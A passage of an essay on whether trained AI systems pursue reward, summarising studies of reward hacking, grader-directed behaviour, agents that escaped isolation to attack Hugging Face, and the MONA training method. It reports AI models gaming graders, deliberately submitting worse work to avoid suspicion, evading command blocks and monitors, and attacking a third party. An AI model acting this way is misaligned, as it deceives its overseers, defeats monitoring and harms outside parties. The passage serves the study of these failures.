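METR notes in a footnote that o3 receives no reward in these tests. Rather than reward, o3 may have been pursuing a high score, which had accompanied reward in training, or it may have been repeating methods that had worked then. On a task about programming contests, it often tried to read answer files that did not exist. That looks like a habit, although a system pursuing a high score on the false assumption that the files existed would do the same.

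A clearer case of habit comes from a reward model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona. As Rogero recounts, the reward model happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it began to mention these creatures, and OpenAI used their answers to train other models, which picked up the same habit. Reward explains how the habit arose, but we need not suppose that any model mentioned goblins in order to get reward.

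Other cases from 2026 look more purposeful. When Qwen's developers blocked commands that agents had been using to find answers, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands. A fixed habit would not adapt like this, though training could also produce a general habit of looking for workarounds. Rogero finds that studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often.

According to Rogero's summary, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which learned to reward hack also became far more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*, worked better.

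Inoculation prompting bears on whether trained systems pursue reward because it changes the instruction and leaves the scoring alone. The same high-scoring hack can lead to different behaviour elsewhere, depending on whether the model was disobeying when it used the hack. This fits Turner's view that reward reinforces whatever produced the action. But Rogero notes that inoculation prompting has known gaps and that researchers don't understand well why it works.

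### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Some models mention graders in their written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But written reasoning doesn't always reveal when a model is targeting the grader. In tests of two versions of o3, the models reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

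Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed and measured how its behaviour changed. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They avoided stating these preferences in the prompt because a model might recognize a test and give the answer it thought the testers wanted.

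Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise, at an early and a late stage of o3's reinforcement learning:

| Stage of training | Grader believed to reward completion | Grader believed to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

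The late version's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. A model that had a fixed habit of finishing tasks, or that cared only about keeping promises, would show no difference between the two columns.

The trend also appeared with harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use in code. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more often, although the strength of the trend varied from test to test. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little between versions, so growing deference to any authority in the documents doesn't explain the trend. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

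This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a system aim at its grader's verdict, as the improved selection argument predicts. However, these versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results may not apply to the released model. The test also doesn't distinguish seeking approval for its own sake from seeking it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. No model had the option of raising its reward without doing anything for the grader to judge, so it is still unclear whether any of them meets Turner's stronger definition.

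### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

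Many of these agents' tasks were impossible to complete as intended. The agents had already worked out how to generate the hidden codes without breaking into anything, so an agent that wanted only the answer could have stopped there. But they believed that the scorer would also read a record of their actions and reject a code obtained improperly. METR judged that the agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

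OpenAI was not using a scorer that read these records. The agents could have passed by submitting the codes, but they spent days trying to satisfy a check that did not exist. This makes the attack hard to explain as a simple habit of grabbing answers, and suggests that the agents' beliefs about the scorer guided their actions.

The numbers supporting the judgment about motives are less certain. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail. The analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models involved in the attack, though most of the agents were copies of an internal research model.

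Some of the agents' behavior does not look like the pursuit of individual reward. Several joined experiments that could ruin their own tasks but might give the others useful information. Many of them thought they could no longer pass because they had seen an improperly obtained code. One reasoned that its "own utility" was perhaps "already near zero", so the sacrifice was rational. An agent interested only in its own score would have lost little by helping but gained nothing, so another motive is needed to explain why it helped. METR found a general inclination to help other agents, and one researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. But another agent cancelled an experiment minutes before submitting its work because it thought the risk to its own task was too high.

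Training may also have made this behaviour habitual. According to Rogero, OpenAI kept training its models while they were exploiting an internal system, which reinforced cooperative searching for exploits. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The records are consistent with a mixture of concern for the scorer's verdict, learned cooperation and a habit of looking for exploits. Højmark and colleagues varied o3's beliefs, but nobody did this with these agents, so the relative importance of the three factors is unknown.

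### Shortening the horizon

Whatever a system ends up aiming at, training can reinforce a plan with several steps only if credit for the later reward reaches the earlier actions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to cut that connection. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Instead of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, the agent maximizes the immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, A:

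r(s, a) + A(s, a)

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the action's results. The agent can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that the overseer judges sensible in advance.

Suppose the workshop's controller faces a worn machine and has a third option, which is to spend one period rigging its meter to read 10 for ever. A manager who doesn't know about this trick approves of repairs, and values each one at 7.5, the discounted benefit of having a good machine:

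| Action | Ordinary return, γ = 0.9 | Reward now | Manager's approval | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 53.0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Repair | 54.5 | −2 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Rig the meter | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The returns for running and repairing assume that the controller doesn't rig the meter afterwards. Ordinary training favours rigging the meter because the later readings count towards the return. Under MONA they don't count, so the controller repairs the machine, and the manager doesn't have to detect or forbid the rigging. With γ = 0 and no approval, the controller would run the machine instead.

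Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model wrote tests that were correct but too easy, then poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code, as judged by tests it never saw.

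In the second experiment, a model summarized a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did not learn to do this, and it scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

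In one run in this environment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's signal, so the model would have earned more reward by mentioning nationality openly. It still hid the information. They think this was because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, which limited what it tried. A system seeking the highest reward should have found the easier route, so this result favours the view that reward strengthens behaviour the system already produces.

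The third environment was a grid in which an agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. Each box pushed in earned a reward of 1, each step subtracted 0.01, and the episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. The agent could get both boxes in by first using one to block the camera. If pushing in one box took 5 steps and blocking the camera to push in both took 15, the total rewards would be 0.95 and 1.85.

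Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon directly. An agent that optimized one step at a time did not learn to block the camera, while agents with long horizons did. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizons let the agent perform well without blocking the camera.

Both sides of the dispute can explain these results. If training produces systems that pursue reward, MONA removes their reason to plan for later reward. If training only reinforces behaviour, MONA stops later reward from reinforcing the first step of a multi-step reward hack. Neither explanation rules out long-term aims from another source, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a "character" instilled in a model might lead it to reward hack over several steps.

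MONA also does not prevent one-step tricks. In the programming environment, the model could still write code that returns the expected answer to each test. An agent trained with MONA also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about whether an action is a good idea. The overseer's approval must not depend on what the action leads to. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the hidden signals about nationality returned.

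MONA's main drawback is that the agent cannot learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that expert players at first took for a blunder, and Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have struggled to find it. In Go, a win is exactly what the designers wanted, so learning from results is safe and MONA would only make the program weaker. MONA is more useful when the reward is a poor guide to what people want and they cannot judge the agent's strategy. Farquhar and colleagues developed it for future systems whose plans people might not understand. They do not recommend it for current systems, where they would improve monitoring first.
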